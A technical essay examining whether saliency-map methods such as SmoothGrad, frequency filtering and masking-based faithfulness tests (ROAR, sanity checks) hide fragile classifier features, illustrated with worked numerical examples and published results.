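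In a Reddit discussion of the paper, Andrew Ilyas, posting as andrew_ilyas, explained what he thought was new. Until then, researchers could argue that the brittleness of networks only made it harder to find the features they truly use, and that a better search would find them. But if fragile patterns are among the features networks use, then a method that avoids them is "really hiding something, and not just doing better optimization". One commenter objected that every explanation leaves out some features, and that fragile ones are unlikely to change the answer on natural photographs. Ilyas replied that whether hiding them is good or bad is a separate question. All this is compatible with the weak reading, but elsewhere in the thread he came closer to the strong one, saying that fragile features seem like "a fundamental barrier" to descriptions of a model that are both accurate and meaningful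 to people.

The commenter PackedSnacks doubted that a feature must be important just because an adversary can use it to flip a decision. Suppose a model uses 100 features with equal spread, most of which have tiny weights. An explanation that lists only the largest weights leaves out little that matters, yet an adversary can flip the decision by pushing a minor feature far beyond its usual range. PackedSnacks proposed removing the fragile features and measuring how much the model's performance drops.

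This objection holds for some features but not others. In the earlier two-input classifier with the score x₁ + 40x₂, rescaling both inputs to have equal spread gives weights of 1.4 for x₁ and 4.5 for the fragile x₂, so an explanation without x₂ would omit the more important input. But the objection does hold for an input that also has a weight of 40 and always stays within 0.001 of zero.

### Smoothness penalties and random shifts

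Image inversion is the oldest of the three cited methods. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) try to reconstruct a photograph from the activations it produces in a network by searching for an image whose activations match. Many images match almost equally well, so they add a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels to favour smooth images.

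Such a penalty can be larger for a barely visible pattern than for an obvious one. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels in a row of 100. A gradual change from black (0) to white (1) along the row has a penalty of 0.010. If the pixels instead alternate between 0.01 lighter and 0.01 darker than mid-grey, the penalty is 0.040, although hardly anyone could see the pattern. Even if the network responds to the alternation, the search will tend to remove it unless doing so worsens the match by more than it reduces the penalty.

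Ilyas and colleagues used a similar search to make their robustified photographs, but without a smoothness penalty. When they matched the activations of a standard network instead of a robust one, the result looked more like the unrelated starting photograph than the target. Yet classifiers trained on such images, with the targets' labels, recognised normal photographs well. Changes that people would hardly notice were therefore enough to imitate the activations of a different picture. A smoothness penalty discourages these changes, so the search has to match the activations with visible features. The reconstruction then looks like the original photograph, and a viewer may conclude that the activations mainly record visible things.

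This is good evidence from real networks that the prior affects what the viewer learns. It shows that the search can match the activations without visible features, but not that the network ignores those features.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) synthesise images that strongly activate a chosen unit. An unconstrained search for such images tends to produce dense, high-frequency patterns that look like noise. One remedy is to penalise high frequencies, which has much the same effect as the smoothness penalty. Another is to shift the image by a few random pixels before each step.

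Random shifts suppress patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. Shifting the faint alternation by one pixel swaps its lighter and darker pixels. If a unit responds to one version and is inhibited by the other, about half of the steps strengthen the pattern and the rest weaken it, so it never builds up. A texture that the unit detects at any position will survive the shifts, even if it is very fine. The two remedies therefore remove different patterns, and a fragile pattern might survive either one.

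PackedSnacks pointed out that a visualisation can omit some features and still show the others accurately. Ilyas agreed that a standard classifier also uses features that are not fragile, but maintained that pictures without any fragile features misrepresent what the model has learned. They disagree mostly about emphasis, since both accept that the pictures are incomplete.

### What averaging over noise does

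SmoothGrad imposes its prior by averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input rather than through an explicit penalty. The effect of this averaging can be calculated exactly.

Suppose that the output contains a component sin(ωx). The angular frequency ω measures how quickly the component swings up and down as the input value x changes, and one full swing takes a change of 2π/ω. The gradient of this component is ω cos(ωx). Now add noise ε, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and take the average:

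E[ω cos(ω(x + ε))] = ω cos(ωx) · E[cos(ωε)] − ω sin(ωx) · E[sin(ωε)]

The last average is zero because positive and negative noise are equally likely. When the noise follows a bell curve, E[cos(ωε)] equals exp(−σ²ω²/2). SmoothGrad therefore multiplies each component of the gradient by this factor, which is close to 1 for slow components and close to 0 for fast ones.

Consider a model with two inputs, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

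f = x₁ + 0.5 sin(50x₂)

The second term accounts for about 27% of the output's variance. The model clearly uses x₂, since moving it from 0 to 0.031 raises the output by 0.5, as much as moving x₁ by 0.5 does. At x₂ = 0, the plain gradient is (1, 25). With σ = 0.1, smoothing multiplies the second term's gradient by exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004, so the smoothed gradient is (1, 0.0001).

Both explanations are misleading. The plain gradient makes x₂ look 25 times as important as x₁, although x₂ accounts for less of the variation. The smoothed gradient makes x₂ look unused. The noise is 5% of the inputs' range, which is half the low end of the range that Smilkov and colleagues found to work best. More noise would damp the fast term further.

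SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noise, which gives the same result as taking the gradient of the noise-averaged function. In the example, the averaged function is x₁ + 0.000002 sin(50x₂). SmoothGrad gives the correct gradient of this smoother function, not of the function the model computes.

The figure of 0.0001 assumes an unlimited number of noisy copies. With the 50 copies that Smilkov and colleagues considered sufficient, the score for x₂ would still vary by about 2.5 in either direction between runs. Reducing this variation to 0.1 would take about 31,000 copies. In practice, instead of disappearing from the map, a fast component may turn into random speckle, which a viewer has no reason to take seriously.

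SmoothGrad does not remove every fragile feature. The score x₁ + 40x₂ has the same gradient everywhere, so averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input leaves the fragile input x₂ with a gradient of 40. How much SmoothGrad dampens a feature depends on how quickly the gradient changes as the input changes, not on how faint the pattern is or how easily an adversary can reverse it.

Whether SmoothGrad erases fragile patterns in real photographs depends on how sharply a network's response changes as a photograph moves along them. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Ilyas and colleagues moved each photograph by a distance of up to 0.5. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 to all 3,072 numbers moves a photograph by about 5.5 in total, but the direction is random, so the typical movement along any one direction is only 0.1. Suppose the network's response along the adversary's direction goes from its lowest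 to its highest point over a distance of 0.5. A full cycle then takes a distance of 1, so ω is about 6.3. SmoothGrad would keep 82% of this component at σ = 0.1 and 45% at σ = 0.2, the ends of the recommended range.

By this rough estimate, SmoothGrad would weaken such a pattern but not erase it. The loss could be greater than this, because noise in all the other directions also changes which of the network's units are active. The sine example proves that SmoothGrad can hide a feature the classifier uses, but it doesn't prove that SmoothGrad routinely hides such features in photographs.

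### The choice of noise decides what looks important

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes the same effect in terms of signal processing. Taking a gradient multiplies each component by its frequency, so it acts as a high-pass filter, while averaging over noise acts as a low-pass filter. SmoothGrad does both, so it emphasises a band of frequencies in between. Among components of equal size, it gives the highest score to those with frequency ω = 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

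To see what this means for an explanation, suppose that a model adds up four inputs, each through a term 0.5 sin(ωx) with a different frequency. Each term can raise or lower the output by 0.5. At x = 0, the inputs get these scores:

| Frequency ω of the term | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.003 |
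| 50 | 25 | 0.0001 | 0 |

A different input ranks highest in each column, so people who try several noise levels and keep the clearest map are also choosing which features look important. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn of the temptation to adjust the settings until the explanation shows what one thinks it should.

They recommend squaring the gradients before averaging them. According to their formula, noise also damps the fast components of squared gradients, by a factor of e⁻⁵⁰ in the two-input sine example. A direct calculation contradicts this. The squared gradient for x₂ is 625 cos²(50ε), which averages 312.5 over the noise, half its value without noise. Positive and negative gradients cancel in an ordinary average, but squared gradients can't cancel because they are never negative. Averaging them gives about (1, 312), which exaggerates the fast term instead of hiding it.

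The error is that the derivation replaces a product of two functions with a convolution, which blurs one function with the other. The formula for ordinary gradients is correct. Mehrpanah and colleagues also use the faulty formula to prove that the squared version can give contradictory explanations when the noise level changes. That proof fails, although the table shows such reversals for ordinary SmoothGrad.

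Their experiments with squared gradients do not depend on the formula. On ImageNet, squaring improved SmoothGrad's score on a deletion test from 0.179 to 0.157, where lower is better. This fits the idea that ordinary averaging discards something the model uses. But squaring also removes the sign of each gradient, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Measuring how much a method smooths

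So far, frequency has meant how quickly the output changes as one input value changes. A map also has spatial frequencies, which describe how abruptly the scores change from one pixel to the next. A speckled map has much more high-frequency content than a map with one soft bright patch.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, use spatial frequency to measure how much faithfulness is lost through smoothing. They treat a smoothed explanation as the plain gradient of a smoother substitute model, like the averaged function in the sine example. The explanation gap is the squared difference between the gradients of the original and substitute models, summed over the data. The substitute model usually exists only implicitly, so they estimate the gap from the difference in expected frequency between the plain and smoothed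 gradient maps. Expected frequency is the average spatial frequency in a map, weighted by how strongly each frequency occurs.

The frequencies below are averages over 1,000 images, in units of one ten-thousandth. For a convolutional network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the plain gradient had an expected frequency of 0.390. SmoothGrad reduced this to 0.286 and Grad-CAM to 0.293, while Integrated Gradients left it almost unchanged at 0.396. SmoothGrad had a much smaller effect on two networks trained on ImageNet, reducing the frequency from 0.263 to 0.247 for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and from 0.222 to 0.221 for a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another.

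These results show that SmoothGrad can discard over a quarter of the expected frequency for one network and almost none for another, so how much fine detail it hides depends on the network.

A gap in expected frequency is only a partial test of faithfulness. Shifting or rotating a map does not change the measure, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. But the gap would therefore still be zero if the highlight moved from the dog to the sky while keeping its shape. A large gap shows that a method has altered the gradient map, but a small gap does not rule this out. Using the measure also means taking the plain gradient as correct, and the sine example shows that the plain gradient can badly exaggerate a fast component.

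They also trained the convolutional network with a smoothed version of its ReLU units. Its plain gradient, without any cleaning up, had an expected frequency of only 0.202. This supports Ilyas and colleagues' advice to change the model to get readable explanations.

### Does fine detail come from the network's layers?

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) found that removing fine detail from gradients makes explanations score better on faithfulness. If that detail consisted of features the classifier uses, one would expect removing it to lower the scores.

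FORGrad splits a photograph's gradient map into spatial frequencies, deletes those above a cut-off, and passes the rest to an existing attribution method. Each combination of network and attribution method has its own cut-off, the value that gave the best faithfulness score among those tried on 1,280 ImageNet photographs. FORGrad was then tested on 1,280 different photographs.

The score combines a deletion test with an insertion test, which adds pixels to a blank image, highest-ranked first, and tracks the probability of the predicted class. The score is the insertion result minus the deletion result, so it is high if the probability rises quickly in one test and falls quickly in the other. For ResNet-50, the scores were as follows:

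| Attribution method | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| SquareGrad (averaged squared gradients) | 0.36 | 0.36 |

RISE, a method that hides random parts of the photograph and uses no gradients, did slightly better, at 0.41. But it took 626 seconds to explain 100 photographs, compared with less than one second for the filtered plain gradient.

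The gains come partly from the tuning, because Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same score and could always choose not to filter. The gains still held on new photographs. They came mainly from the insertion test, where the Bayes factor, which compares the evidence for an effect with the evidence against it, was 11.3, compared with only 1.8 for deletion. SquareGrad scored 0.36 even without a filter, so a method can score well without cancelling out fast components.

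Muzellec and colleagues traced much of the fine detail to max-pooling. A max-pooling layer shrinks a grid of activations by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Back-propagation passes the whole gradient to the position of that value and zero to the rest of the block, which produces a checkerboard. An untrained ResNet-50 showed similar checkerboards. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over each block, reduced them. In VGG16, max-pooling without shrinking the grid also reduced the fine detail. The filter helped less with vision transformers, which have no max-pooling.

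The untrained network has learned nothing from photographs, so the checkerboards in its gradients can't be predictive patterns. This is strong evidence that not all fine detail is a hidden feature. A filter that removes checkerboards from a trained network's gradient therefore doesn't hide the kind of pattern that Ilyas and colleagues described.

The checkerboard is still a correct gradient, and it misleads only people who apply it to larger changes. For example, if a unit outputs the larger of two activations, a = 0.51 and b = 0.50, the gradient is 1 for a and 0 for b. This is right for tiny changes, but raising b by 0.05 raises the output by 0.04, so the output depends on b too. Smoothing spreads the score over both activations, which can be more faithful here than the gradient itself.

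A trained network's gradient may contain learned fine patterns as well as checkerboards, and a filter with a single cut-off removes both. To test whether the removed part mattered, Muzellec and colleagues used gradients to predict the network's output for slightly altered photographs. The filtered gradient predicted this output nearly as well as the full one, and better than a gradient of zeros, a shuffled gradient or random noise. They concluded that the high frequencies carry no information.

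That conclusion depends on the alterations they tried. A filtered gradient predicts that an alteration made up entirely of the deleted frequencies will have no effect, whatever the network does. An adversary looks for the small alterations that have the most effect, and these may well contain the deleted frequencies.

### Could the scores detect a lost feature?

Suppose that only four neighbouring pixels in an image matter to a classifier, and that its score is

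(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)/4 + 10 × (p₁ − p₂ + p₃ − p₄)/4

If the pixels have values of 0.55, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.45, their average brightness and the faint alternation each contribute 0.5 to the score. Swapping the lighter and darker pixels changes each value by only 0.1 but lowers the score from 1 to 0.

The gradient at the four pixels is 2.75, −2.25, 2.75 and −2.25. A spatial filter that averages these values gives 0.25 at each pixel, which is the gradient of the average brightness alone. The filtered map therefore loses a feature that supplies half of the score. SmoothGrad would keep this feature, because the gradient is the same for every input and averaging over noisy inputs does not change it.

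The faithfulness score would hardly detect this loss, because the four pixels rank first by size of score in both maps. With either map, setting all four to zero lowers the classifier's score from 1 to 0, and adding them to a black image raises it from 0 to 1. The results can differ only while some of the four are missing, and even then much of the effect comes from the test itself. For example, removing p₁ alone leaves a dark gap that changes the alternation and lowers the classifier's score to −0.51.

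The same holds for a photograph of a dog. If a classifier uses both the dog's outline and a faint texture in its fur, removing the dog removes both, so a map that highlights the dog for its outline can score well even though it no longer shows the texture.

Muzellec and colleagues checked whether the score simply favours smooth maps. They scored maps with one soft patch in a random place and maps with the same values scattered over single pixels. The patches scored −0.018 and the scattered pixels 0.041, while the plain gradient scored 0.189, so smoothness alone does not raise the score. But these maps highlighted random places. Smoothness might still raise the score when a map highlights the right object, because a connected piece of a dog may be easier to recognise than scattered dots.

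Another score, μFidelity, is better suited to fine detail. It measures how well the total importance of a random set of pixels correlates with the drop in the output when those pixels are removed. In the four-pixel example, with each pixel equally likely to be removed or kept, the full gradient would get a correlation of 0.995 and the filtered gradient 0.19. In the experiments on ResNet-50, filtering lowered μFidelity only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.39 for the plain gradient and from 0.45 to 0.44 for SmoothGrad.

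This could mean that the filter removed little that the network uses, but it also means that the improvement on the faithfulness score did not show up here. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to a bias in μFidelity, since randomly scattered pixels scored 0.310 and random patches only 0.140. A measure that gives 0.310 to a meaningless map and 0.390 to a real gradient is too crude to settle the matter. They acknowledge that the choice of metrics is an open question and that new metrics could change their results.

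To detect a lost feature, a researcher has to change that feature and nothing else. In the example, swapping the lighter and darker pixels leaves their location and average brightness unchanged. The full gradient correctly predicts that the score will fall by 1, while the filtered gradient predicts no change.

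## Can faithfulness be tested when the right answer is unknown?

Swapping the lighter and darker pixels exposed the filtered map in the four-pixel example, but only someone who already knew which pattern the classifier used could have designed that test. Nobody knows this about a real classifier unless a researcher has planted the feature, so researchers use tests that don't require that knowledge. Some tests scramble the network and check whether the explanation changes. Others remove the pixels that the explanation ranks highest, sometimes retrain the network, and check how far accuracy falls. These tests have shown that several popular methods give unreliable explanations of a network. The tests are much worse at detecting that a map has left out a fragile pattern, especially one that shares its pixels with something visible.

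### Scrambling the weights or the labels

If a network loses what it has learned, an explanation of it should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compares the saliency map at each stage with the original. A variant randomises only one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained. They ran the test in 17 stages on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and also tested smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

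The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. Large networks can memorise even meaningless labels, and each one tested scored above 95% on its shuffled training set but did no better than guessing on new images. The maps for these networks should therefore differ from those for a network trained on the correct labels. If an explanation of a CT scan stayed the same for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have shown how the scans relate to the real diagnoses.

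The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed. SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially when the labels were random. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient map but sets negative values to zero each time the signal passes back through a ReLU. It failed because its maps stayed almost the same on every network and dataset, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues scrambled.

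With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several stages of scrambling, so someone looking at the map could easily mistake a scrambled network for a trained one. The sizes of the scores also still correlated with the original ones, but their signs became random almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled. The outline survives because the method multiplies averaged gradients by the difference between the input and a baseline. A handwritten digit has a background of exactly zero, so with a black baseline only the strokes can have nonzero scores, whatever the weights are.

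### Why an untrained network draws edges

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that guided backpropagation maps look much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. They attributed this partly to how convolutional layers work.

A gradient map can highlight an edge even if the network's filter was never trained to find edges. Suppose a row of pixels has a brightness of 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right. A filter computes twice each pixel minus its right-hand neighbour, a ReLU sets negative results to zero, and the network outputs the sum. In the flat parts, all results are positive, so every pixel has a gradient of 2 − 1 = 1. Where dark meets bright, the filter gives 2 × 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.4, which the ReLU sets to zero, so this result adds nothing to the gradient. The last dark pixel therefore has a gradient of −1,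 and the first bright pixel has a gradient of 2.

This also affects the plain gradient, which in a deep network still changes when the weights do. Guided backpropagation loses more because it discards negative signals from later layers, and those signals help distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, under certain conditions even with random weights. A network that cannot recognise birds would give nearly the same outline of the animal as one that can, even though the outline is a plausible explanation of the answer "bird".

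### How much a pass or a failure proves

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that the results of weight scrambling depend on the images. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object. Their maps will then look alike even if the method describes each network correctly. So Yona and Greenfeld made images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another the digit. A good method should highlight a different object for each network, and a random network's map should differ from both. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

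This weakens but does not overturn the case against guided backpropagation. The method apparently can show which of two objects a network responds to, but on ordinary photographs its maps still change so little that they would be useless for finding a fault in the weights.

Scrambling from the top down can also make a faithful explanation fail the test. Suppose two hidden units have activations of 10 and 0.1, and we replace the weights connecting them to the output with random numbers from the same bell curve. The first unit still contributes more to the output 99.4% of the time. A faithful explanation of the half-scrambled network should therefore still highlight whatever activates that unit, so it would fail a test that requires a completely different map. This problem does not account for the failure of guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same even after every layer had been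 scrambled.

Passing the tests proposed by Adebayo and colleagues is weaker evidence than failing them, because a method can pass without explaining anything. For example, a method that used a network's weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass because it would give completely different maps for different networks. Adebayo and colleagues therefore present their tests as a way to rule methods out.

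Scrambling a model's weights can fail to reveal that an explanation omits a fragile feature. In the earlier example f = x₁ + 0.5 sin(50x₂), SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives scores of (1, 0.0001). Reversing the sign of the weight on x₁ changes the scores to (−1, 0.0001), so SmoothGrad passes the scrambling test even though it omits x₂. To expose the omission, we would have to remove only the sine term and see that the scores hardly change. We would need to know which weights produce that term, and in a real network they are seldom neatly separate from the others.

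### Masked images are unfamiliar

Deletion tests examine the network's output rather than its weights, but they have to replace the pixels they remove with something, such as grey dots. The network was not trained on photographs with thousands of grey dots, so it may fail because of the dots rather than because of the missing pixels.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. This reduced a ResNet-50 network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs masked in the same way scored 63.5%. The masked photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the first network could not use it.

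An oversensitive classifier makes this worse. As in the earlier example, an input may have a large weight but hardly vary in the data, so it contributes almost nothing until a mask shifts it. An explanation that highlights this input would then score well on the deletion test, even though the mask created most of the effect.

### Retraining on the masked images

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain, to separate the loss of information from the shock of the mask. It works as follows:

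1. Train a network and compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. Rank the pixels in each image by their scores, and replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over five training runs.
5. Compare the result with those for a random ranking of the pixels and for a simple edge detector.

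Removing the pixels that a good explanation ranks highest should cause a large drop in accuracy, because those pixels carry the information. Hooker and colleagues first checked this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the inputs were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

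They then tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet, on Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and on Birdsnap (photographs of birds). The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks after the removal of 90% of the pixels, so lower numbers are better:

| Ranking of the pixels | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 69.6% | 44.3% |
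| Plain gradient | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1% | 65.0% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 8.3% | 12.4% |

All the basic methods did worse than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad did worse than the plain gradient it averages. Squared SmoothGrad, also called SquareGrad, did far better than any of them. The pattern was similar on ImageNet, with 63.5% for random removal, 66.8% for the plain gradient and 11.1% for squared SmoothGrad.

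### Why SmoothGrad did worse than chance

Part of the answer is that Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels by their signed scores, so a strongly negative pixel came last. In the four-pixel example, the gradient is 2.75, −2.25, 2.75 and −2.25, and every other pixel in the image scores zero. A signed ranking puts the two negative pixels, which the classifier depends on heavily, below all the pixels it ignores.

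The real data show signs of the same problem. Hooker and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest. On Food 101, networks trained on the 10% of pixels that SmoothGrad scored highest reached 83.3% accuracy. Networks trained on the 10% it scored lowest reached 83.1%, as in the table, while a random 10% gave only about 68%. So the pixels at both ends of SmoothGrad's ranking were informative, and the removal test left the lowest-ranked ones in place.

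Ranking by squared scores removes this handicap, but squaring alone made the basic methods only slightly better than random. Squaring and averaging together produced the large gain. This fits the earlier finding that fast components of a gradient cancel in an ordinary average but not in an average of squares. Hooker and colleagues did not determine the cause, but observed that squared SmoothGrad tends to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels scattered over the image.

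The reverse test also ranks the two versions in the opposite order. Networks retrained on images that kept the top 10% of pixels scored 83.3% with SmoothGrad and 73.1% with squared SmoothGrad, where higher is better. One possible reason is that the mask itself carries information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can detect where pixels are missing. The original network's gradients determine those positions, so a speckled mask may help reveal the original network's answer.

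### Retraining tests the data more than the network

A more basic flaw is that ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network and never tests the original one it is supposed to check. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ, but argue that if the retrained network's accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original too. This inference can fail in the two-input example, where a visible input x₁ predicts the class 84.1% of the time and a faint, fragile input x₂ predicts it 97.7% of the time.

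Suppose the original classifier is robust and uses only x₁, so the correct explanation names x₁. If we remove x₁ and retrain in the ordinary way, the new classifier uses x₂ and scores 97.7%. If we instead follow a wrong explanation and remove x₂, the new classifier scores 84.1%. Because the score is lower after removing x₂, ROAR rates the wrong explanation above the correct one.

Now suppose the original is an ordinary classifier that relies mostly on x₂. ROAR's ranking is now correct, but the retrained classifiers get exactly the same two scores as before, so the test can't distinguish the two situations. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as indicating how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, rather than measuring one particular model.

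Hooker and colleagues recommend that any inputs the original model is known to ignore be masked before retraining. They consider this unnecessary for deep networks, which can use all their inputs. But when the dispute is over fragile patterns, the test is meant to find out whether the network ignores them, so the answer can't be assumed beforehand.

### A random rectangle scores well

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a mask's ROAR score also depends on its shape. They trained ResNet-50 on photographs of 200 bird species after removing pixels in two ways, neither based on any network. Accuracy was 71.0% when they removed half of the pixels at random, but 28.2% when they removed a single randomly placed rectangle of the same area. With 90% of the pixels removed, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. Scattered removal leaves enough of the bird for the network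 to fill in the gaps, while a rectangle can cover the bird completely.

They then blurred the maps of several attribution methods before ranking the pixels. The blurring used only the finished map, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, it could not add information about the network. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal rates. Results on ROAD, a variant of the test designed to reduce such distortions, improved in 78 of 81.

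*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a smaller case of this on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA, and the paper suggested that Grad-CAM's smooth maps were the likely reason. Smoothing the InputIBA maps removed the gap.

Blurring could still be a real improvement, because it can spread a score from one pixel in a max-pooling block to its neighbours, which also matter once the change is large enough. Song and colleagues claim only that a better ROAR score is not evidence of more information about the network. The rectangle's result is harder to dismiss, since the rectangle contains no such information and still scores well. That result also makes it less clear how much of squared SmoothGrad's lead comes from finding the right features rather than from removing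 compact areas.

An explanation prior that favours smooth maps can raise the score that researchers might use to test the claim that such priors hide fragile patterns.

### Could a mask expose a missing pattern?

A deletion test can detect a fragile feature that the map omits if the feature lies in different pixels from those the map highlights. If an explanation of the ordinary classifier in the two-input example named only x₁, deleting x₁ and retraining would still give 97.7% accuracy, a sign that the explanation had missed something. If a faint pattern covers the whole photograph, removing the dog may leave enough of the pattern in the background for a retrained network to recognise the class. But it would be uncertain whether the network had used the pattern, because it could also recognise the class from visible grass or a lead.

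When the faint pattern lies in the dog's fur, any mask over the dog also removes the pattern, so the score does not show that the explanation left it out. Retraining does not help, because the new network is trained without either the outline or the texture. A finer mask would help only if it could change the texture without changing the outline, which would mean editing a pattern that somebody has already identified rather than removing pixels.

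### When faithfulness scores disagree

Even where masks cause no problems, faithfulness scores can contradict one another. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a model with four inputs for which three common criteria each give a different explanation the best score. Two of the criteria are the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores of DeYoung and colleagues, applied to the two highest-ranked inputs. The third is infidelity, which treats an explanation's scores as predictions of how much the output will fall when inputs are removed. If an input has a score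 of 3, removing it should lower the output by 3. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions.

The model outputs 20 when all four inputs are present. Removing only input 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1. With just two inputs present, the output is 1 for inputs 1 and 2, 7 for inputs 2 and 3, 6 for inputs 3 and 4, and 5 for inputs 1 and 4. The three explanations do as follows:

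| Scores for inputs 1 to 4 | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one input, so it has the best infidelity. But inputs 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, which is 19 below the full output, so it has the worst sufficiency. It also has the worst comprehensiveness, because inputs 3 and 4 still produce 6 after inputs 1 and 2 are removed. All three scores are correct. They differ because input 1 matters a great deal when the other three inputs are present and very little when only input 2 is, so "the most important inputs" has no single meaning here.

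The example is artificial and doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice. It shows that they can occur even in a model that isn't strange, since adding an input never lowers this model's output. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. People can check an explanation only after specifying what it means, and the right meaning depends on what the explanation is for.

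An explanation can meet some definitions of fidelity while omitting a feature that the classifier uses. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, define fidelity as keeping enough of the image for the classifier to give the same answer. Their method finds a small set of pixels that does this, with an error rate that the user chooses. For the two-input classifier with the score x₁ + 40x₂, setting the fragile input x₂ to zero typically lowers the score from 5 to 1 without changing the class. An explanation that names only x₁ therefore meets this standard, although x₂ supplied 80% of the score.

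Sufficiency is stricter because it compares probabilities. If we convert the scores to probabilities with a softmax over the score and a fixed 0, removing x₂ lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.73, which reveals the omission. In a photograph, the test would reveal the omission only if the fragile pattern lay outside the highlighted pixels.

For some uses, an omission is the most serious error. In the United States, lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rules for credit scoring systems, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, they may not leave out any of these reasons. A list of factors sufficient to produce the refusal could break that rule by omitting one, yet still have perfect fidelity in Alkhatib and Lowry's sense.

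### Preferences for certain words and positions

Attribution methods can also favour certain inputs before a model has learned anything about them. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for this bias in text. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random rows of full stops and commas, and gave each sequence a random label. They trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, to predict the labels. Because the labels were random, there was nothing to learn, and the models performed at chance. Over many sequences, an unbiased method should therefore rank each position as the most important about equally often.

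The six methods that Kamp and colleagues tested did not spread their scores evenly. The paper measured the distance from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. On the rows of full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, and in ModernBERT it strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Integrated Gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16, but in ModernBERT it tended to pick full stops over commas. On sequences of 18 different punctuation marks, ModernBERT's explanations showed, on average, less preference for position than BERT's and more preference for particular marks.

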